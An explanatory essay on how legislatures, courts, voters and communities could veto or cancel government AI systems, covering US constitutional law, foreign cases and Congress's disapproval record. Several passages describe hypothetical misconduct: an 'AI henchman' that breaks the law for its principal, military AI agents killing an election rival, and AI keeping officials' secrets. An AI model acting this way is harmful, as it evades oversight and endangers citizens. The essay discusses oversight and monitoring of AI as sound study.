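# Human veto rights over government AI systems and how to enforce them

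## What would it mean to have a veto over a government's AI?

A veto over a government's AI lets someone other than the agency that wants a particular AI system stop the state from using it. The holder might be a parliament, a city council, a court, the voters of a state, or the one person whose benefits are at stake. If the holder refuses, the agency must not start using the system, or must stop using it if it already has, whether or not the agency agrees.

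The systems in question are sovereign AI systems, meaning AI systems that a state owns, commissions or runs. In policy debates the word usually covers more ground. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* uses "AI sovereignty" for the drive by governments to control the models, training data and cloud computing inside their borders, which takes in everything from a Thai state agency's language model to a $4 billion Brazilian investment plan. A national chatbot that helps with homework raises few questions about public authority, so the concern here is mostly with systems that help the state investigate, decide, pay or punish. (Some AI safety writers, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, use "sovereign" in a different sense, for an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world by itself, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence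 15* explains.)

Such systems are no longer rare. In November 2026, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a strategy that, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*, aims to transform half of all government sectors, services and processes within two years through agentic AI, which carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. In the United States, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses that 41 federal agencies reported for 2025, up 69% in a year. Many are back-office tools, but 17 help the Social Security Administration deliver services and process benefits, and 170 support law enforcement at the Department of Justice. A few check the bureaucracy itself. One federal agency for children and families has two tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders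 against diversity programmes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister.

### What counts as a veto

Many arrangements give people a say over these systems without giving them a veto. An ethics board's critical report is advice, and a request for public comments is consultation. The agency may read either and carry on as before. An appeal has more force, since a claimant who wins gets her payment back, but the system keeps processing other cases. A right to refuse an automated decision differs from an appeal because it removes the system from her case, whatever result it would have produced.

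Human supervision is the arrangement that people most often mistake for a veto. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues that a reviewer can satisfy the formal requirement for supervision while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the machine. He writes that someone must have the power to suspend the deployment. He is right, but it also matters who holds that power. If that person works for the agency, and the head of the agency can overrule or replace her, her power is a good internal control but not a veto.

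### The case for a veto, and against it

The main argument for a veto is that AI would replace people who can refuse orders. A president can do very little alone. Orders pass through soldiers, prosecutors, tax officers and clerks, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives three reasons why American officials sometimes resist. The law protects them from reprisals at work if they refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute them if they do break it, and they have political and moral commitments of their own. During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, various military commanders also refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says this probably prevented something worse.

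Software has none of these reasons to refuse unless someone builds them in. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by O'Keefe and co-authors, expects that, without a legal requirement to the contrary, developers will optimise government AI for obedience to its principals and ultimately to the president. The result would be what the article calls an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. In one hypothetical scenario from the article, a president in 2032 secretly orders military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. An article in Lawfare points out that human members of the armed forces would have a legal duty to refuse such an order.

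*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument from individual orders to a government's general dependence on its police and army. If a government antagonises them too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated security forces weaken that dependence, and better surveillance makes protest easier to predict and shut down.

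Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the need for many people's cooperation as "a natural check" on illegitimate power. It asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Whether an AI obeys such requests is therefore a design choice, but this safeguard works only if the supplier writes it, the model follows it, and the government buys that model rather than a more compliant one. A veto would return the power to refuse to people, in a publicly identified body. It would not fully reproduce the old check, because a single committee is easier to capture or frighten than thousands of officials who each have to be won over.

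An obvious objection is that officials are unreliable guardians. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list scandals that insiders exposed, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but human soldiers also committed those crimes. The discretion that lets a clerk resist an unlawful order also lets the clerk obstruct a lawful policy that people voted for, or treat an applicant unfairly out of dislike. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter do not defend the human bureaucracy as efficient, and some of them think AI could fix many of its problems.

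Auditors can't search a human official's private motives. Forethought argues that they could, at least in principle, check an AI system far more thoroughly, because the system writes out its reasoning and leaves a trail that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour.

O'Keefe answers the first of these points in a separate article, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). O'Keefe concedes that individual employees are "also sometimes wicked" but replies that one bad employee can do only so much damage, whereas a single AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies. This is persuasive about the worst case but less so about the ordinary one, since a system that treated claimants better than the average official does would spread that benefit just as widely.

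Brookings is more doubtful about auditing than Forethought, because administrators can trace the logic of a traditional database query that gives an odd result, but why an AI system flagged someone for investigation may be hard to explain or reproduce. They can both be right, since it is much easier to log what a system did than to explain why it did it. Even a perfect log is only useful to someone who is allowed to read it and can act on it. Auditability would therefore probably make a veto better informed, but it seems a rather weak reason to do without one.

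### Who refuses, when, and what silence means

Vetoes differ first in who holds them. The holders in the table below refuse in different ways, and their inaction has different results.

| Holder | How the holder refuses | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Votes a system down, or withholds its approval | Depends on how the law sets the default |
| Voters | Reject a law or decision in a referendum | The law or decision stands |
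| Individual | Objects to an automated decision, or withholds consent | The machine decides, unless the law requires consent |
| Court | Orders the agency to stop, once somebody sues | The system runs |
| Supplier | Declines to sell, or limits use by contract | Before a sale, the agency has no product; after it, the system runs |

A supplier can also count as a veto holder, and in 2026 one tried to use this power. On 4 March the US Department of War (the Pentagon) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to let it use Claude for purposes that included mass domestic surveillance, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). On 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute over that designation. But Anthropic could withhold only its own product, and a department that wants a surveillance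 system can ask a competitor. Suppliers also see little of what happens after a sale, because government contracts often require that they retain no data, as Forethought notes.

Vetoes also differ in timing. A veto before deployment can be used before the system harms anyone, but its holder has only test results and promises to go on. After deployment, the holder can draw on experience, but by then the agency may have paid the contractor, merged the databases and let go the staff who used to do the work by hand, so switching off the system would stop the service. O'Keefe thinks the speed and scale of AI make approval in advance at least as important as review afterwards.

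Vetoes also differ in what happens if the body that holds them does nothing. Under a prior-approval rule, an agency may not use a system until a named body approves it, so inaction blocks the system. Under a disapproval rule, the agency may use the system unless the body rejects it.

Suppose a welfare ministry wants to use a system to score 400,000 housing-benefit claims and suspend payment to the riskiest 2%, or 8,000 households. Tests suggest that a quarter of the suspensions will affect honest claimants. The ministry sends its plan to parliament on 1 March, and the law gives a committee 60 days to consider it. Two weeks later the government calls an election and parliament dissolves, so the committee never meets.

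If the 60 days run out and no elected person has voted on the system, it starts under a disapproval rule. It then suspends payments to 8,000 households, 2,000 of them wrongly. Under a prior-approval rule the system does not start, so those 2,000 households keep their payments, but so do the 6,000 whose payments should have stopped. The choice between the two rules depends on which mistake is worse and which is easier to undo.

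This can happen without an election. If ministries file 40 systems a year and the committee has the staff to study ten, a disapproval rule lets 30 go into service unexamined, while prior approval keeps 30 out of use, including some that would have helped people. The default also determines who gains from delay. Under a disapproval rule, the ministry's allies on the committee can get a system into service by keeping it off the agenda, and under prior approval, the ministry's opponents can block one the same way. O'Keefe favors prior approval, so that AI could not be deployed in the functions most open to abuse unless Congress approved it.

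### Five conditions for a veto that works

A law can give parliament a veto over a government's AI system without making that veto enforceable. To enforce a veto, its holder must learn of the system, be able to judge it, act in time, make it stop, and detect and punish defiance. Failure at any one of these can defeat the veto.

It can be hard to learn that a government AI system exists. American law requires federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but FedScoop reports that the combined list leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. The other agencies report their own uses. Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to include, and that the inventories do not account for AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

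An AI system's name on a list is not enough information to judge it. Agencies labelled 445 of their 2025 uses "high-impact", which requires them to describe safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of that information. Agencies also decide which uses get the label, based on whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. They concluded that 110 uses the rules presumed to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". If a legislature could veto only the systems that agencies label high-impact, the agency that wanted a system would in effect decide whether the veto applied to it.

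The third condition is that the veto can be used in time. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI systems may act faster than courts can intervene, leaving injured citizens to seek remedies afterwards, when they are harder to get and may be inadequate. A committee that meets once a month cannot stop a system that processes a year's claims in a weekend. Requiring approval before the first launch solves this problem for that launch, but not for later updates that change what the system does.

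A veto also has to actually stop the system. In spring 2026, federal agencies faced a deadline to bring certain high-impact uses of AI into line with minimum risk practices or stop using them. Around that time, several agencies changed their AI inventories, in some cases removing the high-impact label. The timing does not prove that any agency was evading the rule, and some of the changes added detail. But an agency that can relabel a system can keep it running without openly defying the rule.

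Defiance can't be punished until someone discovers it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that one can generally verify whether a person is a federal officer, but an AI system that acts online, for instance by hacking a rival politician, may leave no sign of who sent it. They also expect government AI to keep its principals' secrets, so the kind of leaks that exposed earlier abuses would gradually stop as AI took over the work. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, with the legal status of federal records, and automatic alerts to oversight bodies when a system behaves suspiciously. It considers democratic oversight of AI in surveillance and the use of force to be neither in place nor on track.

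## Can public authority lawfully be given to an AI system?

Most constitutions do not ban governments from giving public authority to machines, so a court cannot strike down a deployment on that ground alone, and a human veto has to be created separately. Judges have tended to ask whether a legislature authorised the system and whether a person still answers for what it does, and a government that meets both conditions can automate a great deal.

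### American law, applied to one benefit claim

Suppose the US Social Security Administration buys an AI system that reads medical files and grants or refuses disability benefits without a human examiner. A claimant who is refused could challenge the system's use on four constitutional grounds.

The nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to others. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), Congress has had to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. Courts rarely find that it has failed to do so. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for this reason only in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it voted six to three to uphold a fund that subsidises phone and internet service.

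The claimant would almost certainly lose. The Social Security Act defines disability as being unable to do substantial work because of a medical condition that is expected to last at least a year or end in death. That is ample guidance, and the doctrine concerns what Congress told the agency, not whether the agency uses clerks or software. Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates "major questions", and a claimant might argue that replacing thousands of examiners is one. But the Supreme Court has mostly used that rule against agencies that claimed new powers over the economy, and the agency has long had the power to pay disability benefits.

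She might have a stronger argument under the statute, which directs the Commissioner of Social Security to make the findings and decisions. In *US Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies can normally delegate such powers to their own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress authorizes it. Whether an AI system is a subordinate, an outsider or just a tool is an open question. Congress could settle it in one sentence, so the statute is a weak barrier against a president whose party controls Congress.

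The limits on delegation to private parties are stricter. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Agencies may still use private help if they keep the final decision. The Court upheld the phone subsidy in 2025 partly because the private company that calculates its budget is subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission, even though the commission's rules let the company's figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. In the benefits case, the private party is the vendor, not the AI. The claimant has a real argument that the delegation is unlawful if the vendor can retrain the model, or make it refuse more claims, without asking the agency, but a much weaker one if the agency tests each version and can reject it.

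Under the Appointments Clause, anyone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant authority under federal law is an "officer of the United States". The president, a court or the head of a department must appoint officers, and they must swear an oath, neither of which is possible with software. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges were officers, and ordered a new hearing for a man who had lost before a judge the agency's staff had chosen. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Court let Social Security claimants challenge the appointments of the similar judges who hear their appeals.

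An AI that replaced those judges would therefore be doing a job that requires an officer. Using AI only for the initial decisions would be safer, because the examiners who make them now are ordinary employees and a judge can hear the case afresh. The Appointments Clause thus favors using AI for lower-level decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that humans will pay much attention to them. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court cured a similar defect among patent judges by giving the agency's director the power to review their rulings, but the director doesn't have to review any particular one.

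Due process is probably her best chance. It requires the government to use fair procedures before it takes away someone's property, including benefits the person already receives. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), itself a disability case, a court weighs three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to get it wrong and whether an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. An AI system does well on this test if it makes fewer mistakes than human examiners and people can find and contest the mistakes it does make. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho considered a formula that the state used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The judge ruled against it because its results were arbitrary and the people affected had no fair way to challenge them, but did not rule out formulas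 in general.

### The case that most uses pass, and the objections

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that most government uses of machine learning fit within these doctrines. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. An agency might set it to minimise wrongly refused claims, a far more definite goal than the "public interest" standards that the Supreme Court has accepted for human regulators. Coglianese and Lehr also pointed out that courts distrust private delegates because they might serve themselves, whereas an algorithm has no business interests of its own. On due process, an agency can measure a system's errors on past cases, and if the system errs less often than officials do, the *Mathews* test supports using it.

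The point about objective functions fits a system that an agency trains to predict one thing, such as whether a claimant will return to work, but it fits newer language models poorly. A language model learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. An agency that uses one to decide claims therefore gives it rules in ordinary words and leaves it to interpret them, much as a clerk would. Nobody has specified how much weight it should give a doctor's letter. The system could still pass the nondelegation test, because the intelligible principle has to come from Congress, but it would pass no more easily than a human official.

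The point about self-interest applies to the algorithm but not to the company that sells it. As Caputo observes, the people who rely on an AI system may be unable to tell whether it is aligned with their interests.

A more practical problem is that programmers can change rules when they turn them into code, as Danielle Citron described in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In Colorado, they built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. So even when the legislature sets an intelligible principle, the software may apply a different one. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Citron and Ryan Calo argued that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt, so an agency undermines the reason for giving it that power when it hands its decisions to a system its staff can neither explain nor adjust. This is a good argument about legitimacy,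 but a court seems unlikely to strike down a particular deployment because of it. The argument is also weaker if the system has more expertise than the agency's staff.

Caputo is more hopeful, because courts already supervise agencies whose subject matter they don't understand. They check that the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not ones it made up afterwards. Caputo suggests holding AI to the same standard and, like Forethought, thinks AI might eventually be easier to check than human officials. But a model can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't describe what actually caused its answer, so for now a court would have to take a lot on trust.

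### Germany, Australia and Italy

German constitutional law requires more of the legislature. Under the principle of *Wesentlichkeit*, parliament must decide essential matters, especially those that affect fundamental rights, and may not leave them to the executive. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court applied this principle to software that searches and connects police databases. Hesse was already using a system built on software from the American company Palantir, and Hamburg had passed a law that would have allowed such a system.

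The court held that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their data. Connecting databases can reveal things about people that no single record contains, so police need a justification for the analysis beyond the one for collecting the data. The judges thought self-learning systems could be especially intrusive, because they may develop patterns that no police officer chose and that officers struggle to understand. The two laws set almost no limits on the data or the methods, and let police run an analysis to prevent future crimes even when there was no sufficiently specific danger.

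The judges allowed the software to be used under conditions. A parliament can permit deep analysis for serious and specific dangers only, or permit it more widely if it restricts the data and the methods. The statute must set the basic limits, but it can leave the details to the administration if it requires the authorities to publish them. The judges declared Hamburg's provision void immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to repair its own. Hesse rewrote its law that summer and kept the system. The ruling made elected politicians vote on what the software may do, which is valuable, but a government with a reliable majority can win that vote.

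Australian judges have considered whether a computer's output is a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office had sent a taxpayer a letter saying he could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the tax office then demanded more interest. An official had typed some details into a template, and a computer had produced the letter without the official checking it. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and nobody had concluded that the interest should be waived.

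The rule that only a mind can make a decision worked against Mr Pintarich, because it let the tax office disown a letter its computer had produced. Justice Kerr, who dissented, warned that insisting on a human mental process would undermine administrative law as automation spread. Parliament can avoid this problem by legislating in advance. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the department arrange for computers to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. An Australian version of the benefits system would therefore be lawful on this point, and somebody would be legally responsible for its decisions.

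Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, was more accepting of automation but stricter about explanation. Its judgment no. 2270 of April 2019 concerned teachers whom an education ministry algorithm had sent to posts far from home, apparently without regard to their preferences. The judges saw advantages in automating a large, repetitive task, but they treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that humans write and the machine applies. Officials therefore have to exercise any discretion when they design it and cannot leave it to the software. Those affected must be able to learn how the algorithm works, and a court must be able to review it fully. The ministry could not show how its algorithm had assigned the posts, and the teachers won.

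This reasoning suits a sorting algorithm with fixed rules. It would be much harder to apply to a language model that judges whether a claimant's back pain prevents her from working, because the model would exercise discretion in weighing the evidence, and the judges wanted humans to exercise that discretion beforehand.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than these countries, at least in calling its system a minister. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, would join his cabinet and take charge of public procurement. The legal basis was a single article in the presidential decree of 12 September that appointed Rama. That article made him responsible for setting up and running a virtual AI minister. Two months later, Mazelliu, Xhaferaj and Curraj (2025), in *Protecting Human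 Rights in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, found no other public document meant to regulate the minister.

Critics objected that ministers must be human. According to DW, Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM* called the move symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent. The government replied through the avatar, Diella. Rama played parliament a video of its speech, which included the point that the constitution does not mention flesh or blood (Associated Press, 2025).

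Oversight was also weak. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) reported in January that the system answers to the prime minister's office and executive agencies, and that no parliamentary body is responsible for it. According to EUISS, the European Union's security studies institute, the government has repeatedly said that Diella works under human supervision and that elected officials formally keep the power to decide. Outsiders can't easily check this. When Mazelliu and colleagues asked the state's information agency what its AI projects had cost, it answered that the information was classified and that AI spending was hard to separate from larger projects. They could not find its legal and ethical impact assessments either.

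Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the article and a related sentence in the decree appointing the cabinet. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. Its announcement, published in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), states the sweeping principle that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. But the court found that it could not review the decrees, because they affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, and because the members of parliament were not a party to any conflict of powers between state institutions. It also found that it could not examine whether Diella was eligible for office, because there was no actual officeholder.

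The full reasons followed on 9 November. In the passages that Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes, the majority described the virtual minister as an AI program, a tool for processing procurement data with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

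The court rejected the challenge largely because it agreed with the challengers that a program cannot be a minister. The decision is final and the decrees stand. Still, the principle in the announcement could help a company that loses a tender. If Diella cannot take over anyone's powers, an award that no competent official really made looks open to challenge, although nobody has yet tested this.

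The title may matter less than Albania's 2024 procurement law, which requires an electronic complaints system that uses AI to suspend tender procedures, and to lift the suspensions, automatically. An ordinary act of parliament therefore gives the system real power over public contracts. Mazelliu and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear who is ultimately responsible for the results. A separate government methodology states that AI must not replace human responsibility, but they describe it as advisory.

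### California's proposed amendment

According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to California's constitution on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Any law made in breach of the ban would be invalid. Lawmakers could still use AI for research and to compare and summarise laws. The amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of the legislature and then of voters.

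Krell did not explain who would determine that AI had replaced human judgment, or how. Calo told NPR that such laws need "a level of precision about what it is that can't be used by whom". In 2024 an Arizona legislator, Alexander Kolodin, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. If a chatbot wrote an entire bill, but a legislator read it closely and 60 colleagues debated it, it is unclear whether AI would have replaced human judgment. The amendment would not affect a bill that a lobbyist wrote and nobody read, even though humans deliberated less over it. Legislators already adopt lobbyists' drafts with few changes, as the legal experts NPR interviewed noted.

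Proof would be difficult too. California courts have long followed the enrolled bill rule, which means they accept a properly signed and filed act without investigating how the legislature passed it. The amendment would have to override that rule, and then anyone who disliked a statute could demand its sponsor's chat logs. A court might strike down a law years after people had arranged their affairs around it. A duty to disclose AI drafting before the vote would be less sweeping, but it would let legislators reject the bill before it became law.

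The amendment would go into Article IV, which deals with the legislature. It would not apply to an agency that lets AI decide benefit claims, or to most other sovereign AI systems.

### Is there a core that nobody may delegate?

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) propose a "non-delegable core" of government. They argue that governing authority includes being accountable for its use, so a human must remain answerable for certain decisions however capable the system becomes. They explicitly avoid basing this on machines' lack of judgment, an argument that would weaken with each new model. They also accept that refusing to deploy a system that would serve people better is a failure of government.

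The Albanian case is a useful test of the theory. A human is formally answerable, because the decree names Prime Minister Rama as responsible for Diella and voters can remove him. But he cannot examine every tender, and a voter who suspects that one contract went to the wrong company has little evidence to judge by. Engin and colleagues would not accept this arrangement as enough, since they dispute that the formal presence of a human satisfies accountability. The theory then needs a further requirement, perhaps that the responsible person could have understood the decision and changed it, which a good deal of human bureaucracy would also fail to meet.

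It is also unclear where the core ends. Caputo suggests that humans, or AIs under close human direction, should decide on the military use of autonomous AI and on thresholds for critical risks. Disability benefits are harder to place, because each claim is routine for the agency but may decide whether the claimant keeps her home. American law has a partial precedent in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, which defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Congress wrote that definition with contractors in mind, and it normally excludes gathering information and giving advice. An agency could therefore let AI write every recommendation and have an employee sign them. The German approach seems more workable to me because it doesn't need a fixed list of forbidden tasks. Under it, the more seriously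 a system interferes with people's rights, the more the legislature has to decide itself.

### Must communities consent?

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that AI exercising public power needs more than a vote in the national legislature. They draw on early modern Reformed (Calvinist) political thought, in which the people and their communities form a government by mutual agreement and may lawfully resist it if it breaks the terms. They derive three principles from this. The people must authorise the AI through representative institutions. Communities must have standing to consent to it, contest it or refuse it. Individuals may resist systems that intrude on their conscience, or credibly threaten to, even before any actual harm.

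Of these theories, this one comes closest to a constitutional veto. Mei and Broyde write that tribal governments, tenant councils and other local institutions could authorise or reject algorithmic tools within their own domains, and that local governments could decline federal money that required them to adopt an AI system.

Existing American law supports some of this. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot conscript state officers to run a federal programme, and in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) that it cannot threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money if they refuse to expand the scheme. A state would therefore have a good case for refusing to run a federal AI system with its own staff. But if a federal agency runs the system itself, as in the disability example, the state has nothing to withhold. The Constitution also gives a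 tenant council no governing power of its own. The law gives less support to a right to resist before harm occurs. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that lawyers, journalists and campaigners who feared government surveillance could not sue, because they could not show that interception was certainly impending.

It is also hard in practice to decide which community counts. Suppose a tenant council rejects a system that detects faked applications for public housing. Families on the waiting list may lose the most, and they have no seat on the council. Neighbourhoods, cities and tribes also overlap, so if each can refuse a system, any one of them can block what the others want. Mei and Broyde's theory explains well why local consent matters, but it helps less when communities disagree.

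A legislature could still give a tenant council this veto power by statute, but any later majority could repeal that statute. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) restricts how Congress may cancel an agency's actions, but it would not stop Congress from repealing the statute.

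## Can a legislature cancel an AI deployment after it has begun?

Congress can cancel a federal AI system at any time by passing a statute, but the president can veto it, and a president who wants the system probably will. For about fifty years, Congress could avoid that veto by writing legislative vetoes into its laws. These clauses let both chambers, one chamber, or sometimes a single committee cancel what the executive did under the law without the president's approval.

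### How Congress gained a veto and lost it

The legislative veto began as a bargain between President Herbert Hoover and Congress. In 1929 Hoover wanted to reorganise the federal government without asking Congress to legislate for each change, and he suggested that Congress could review his plans in return. Congress agreed in June 1932, with either chamber able to reject a plan within 60 days. The following January the House rejected all the plans Hoover had submitted. By 1983 presidents had sent Congress 115 reorganisation plans, and Congress had disapproved 23.

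Congress then used the same bargain for wartime powers, arms exports, budgets and agency regulations. By 1975 it had put 295 such procedures into 196 statutes. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out a similar clause for AI. Such a clause would have suited AI well, because Congress could have let agencies automate freely and then canceled any system that a majority came to dislike.

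Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. In 1974, an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The immigration statute let either chamber of Congress reverse that decision. In December 1975, three days before the deadline, the House did so for Chadha and five other people, out of 340 cases a committee had reviewed. Members passed the resolution without a printed copy, a debate or a recorded vote.

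Seven of the nine justices ruled for Chadha. Six of them reasoned that the House's vote was effectively legislation because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers (bicameralism) and then go to the president to sign or veto (presentment), and the House resolution had done neither. A veto by both chambers would also fail because it would still bypass the president.

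The seventh, Justice Powell, wanted a narrower ruling. He objected that the House had acted like a court by deciding whether six named people met a legal test, without giving them a hearing. His reasoning might have allowed a legislative veto over an AI system that handles everyone's claims, but the majority's reasoning does not.

Justice White wrote in dissent that the decision in effect invalidated nearly 200 statutory provisions. He thought it forced Congress either to write laws detailed enough to cover every circumstance or to hand power to agencies and lose control of it. He added that presidents had usually accepted the legislative veto in exchange for broad authority. The majority conceded that the veto might be useful but held that the Constitution puts other values above efficiency. White's dilemma seems worse for AI than for most subjects, because a statute that specified an acceptable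 model in detail would be out of date within months.

### Why 34 senators are enough

Congress replaced many of the old legislative vetoes with the joint resolution of disapproval. Both chambers must pass it, and it then goes to the president like any bill. If the president vetoes it, an override requires two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber.

With every seat filled and every member voting, cancelling an AI deployment over a veto takes 290 of the 435 votes in the House and 67 of the 100 in the Senate. The president can therefore save the system with 34 senators, or with 146 representatives. Absences lower the number further: if only 96 senators vote, 33 are enough. Under a one-chamber veto of the kind the House used against Chadha, 51 senators or 218 representatives could have cancelled the system by themselves. (Under a prior-approval rule, the system's supporters would have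 to find the votes instead.)

In 1986, Congress passed a joint resolution to block President Reagan's sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House. Reagan vetoed it. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short of two-thirds, and the sale went ahead.

### The record since *Chadha*

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn agency rules in general by joint resolution. Agencies must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and members who act within 60 legislative days can use a fast track. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) describes the steps. Thirty senators can pull a disapproval resolution out of committee, and a simple majority can bring it to the floor. Debate is limited to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster.

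Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) counts 42 disapproval resolutions that had become law by December 2025. According to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*, presidents vetoed another 17, including 11 that Joe Biden vetoed in 2023 and 2024. Congress overrode none of those vetoes. Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*, so Congress has cancelled fewer than one in 2,000. Most rules are routine, though, so a low rate is unsurprising.

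Donald Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions, and nearly all of the 42 cancelled rules from an earlier president's administration. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that if Congress adjourns before the 60 days are over, the clock restarts in the next session. A new Congress can then vote to cancel the rules that the previous administration issued late in its term, and send the resolution to a new president who also wants them gone. An AI system that an agency launches in a president's last months could therefore be cancelled this way if the other party wins the election. A system launched in a president's first year is fairly safe from this procedure, because the president who wanted it will still be in office when the 60 days end.

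Congress has had less success with war and arms sales. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 originally let both chambers order troops out of hostilities without the president's agreement. After *Chadha*, Congress added a fast track for joint resolutions. Congress passed one in 2019 to end American involvement in the war in Yemen and another in 2020 to prevent hostilities against Iran. Trump vetoed both, and the Senate failed to override him, with 53 and 49 votes. He also vetoed three resolutions in 2019 against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

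| Power | Disapprovals that passed both chambers | Signed | Vetoed | Vetoes overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Review Act, 1996–2025 | 59 | 42 | 17 | 0 |
| War Powers Resolution, 1973–2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Arms sales, 1986–2025 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

These counts leave out cases where Congress changed a sale without blocking it. Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the Saudi sale in 1986 to win over senators, and other presidents have delayed or trimmed sales that Congress disliked. An agency might give up the most unpopular feature of an AI system to avoid a fight with Congress. But Reagan made his concession because he was about to lose, and a president with 45 loyal senators has little reason to make one.

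### Is an AI deployment a "rule"?

The Congressional Review Act covers only rules, and buying software and switching it on does not obviously count as one. The Act defines rules as agency statements with future effect that implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, or that describe an agency's procedures. It excludes rules about particular named parties, rules on agency management or personnel, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of anyone outside the agency.

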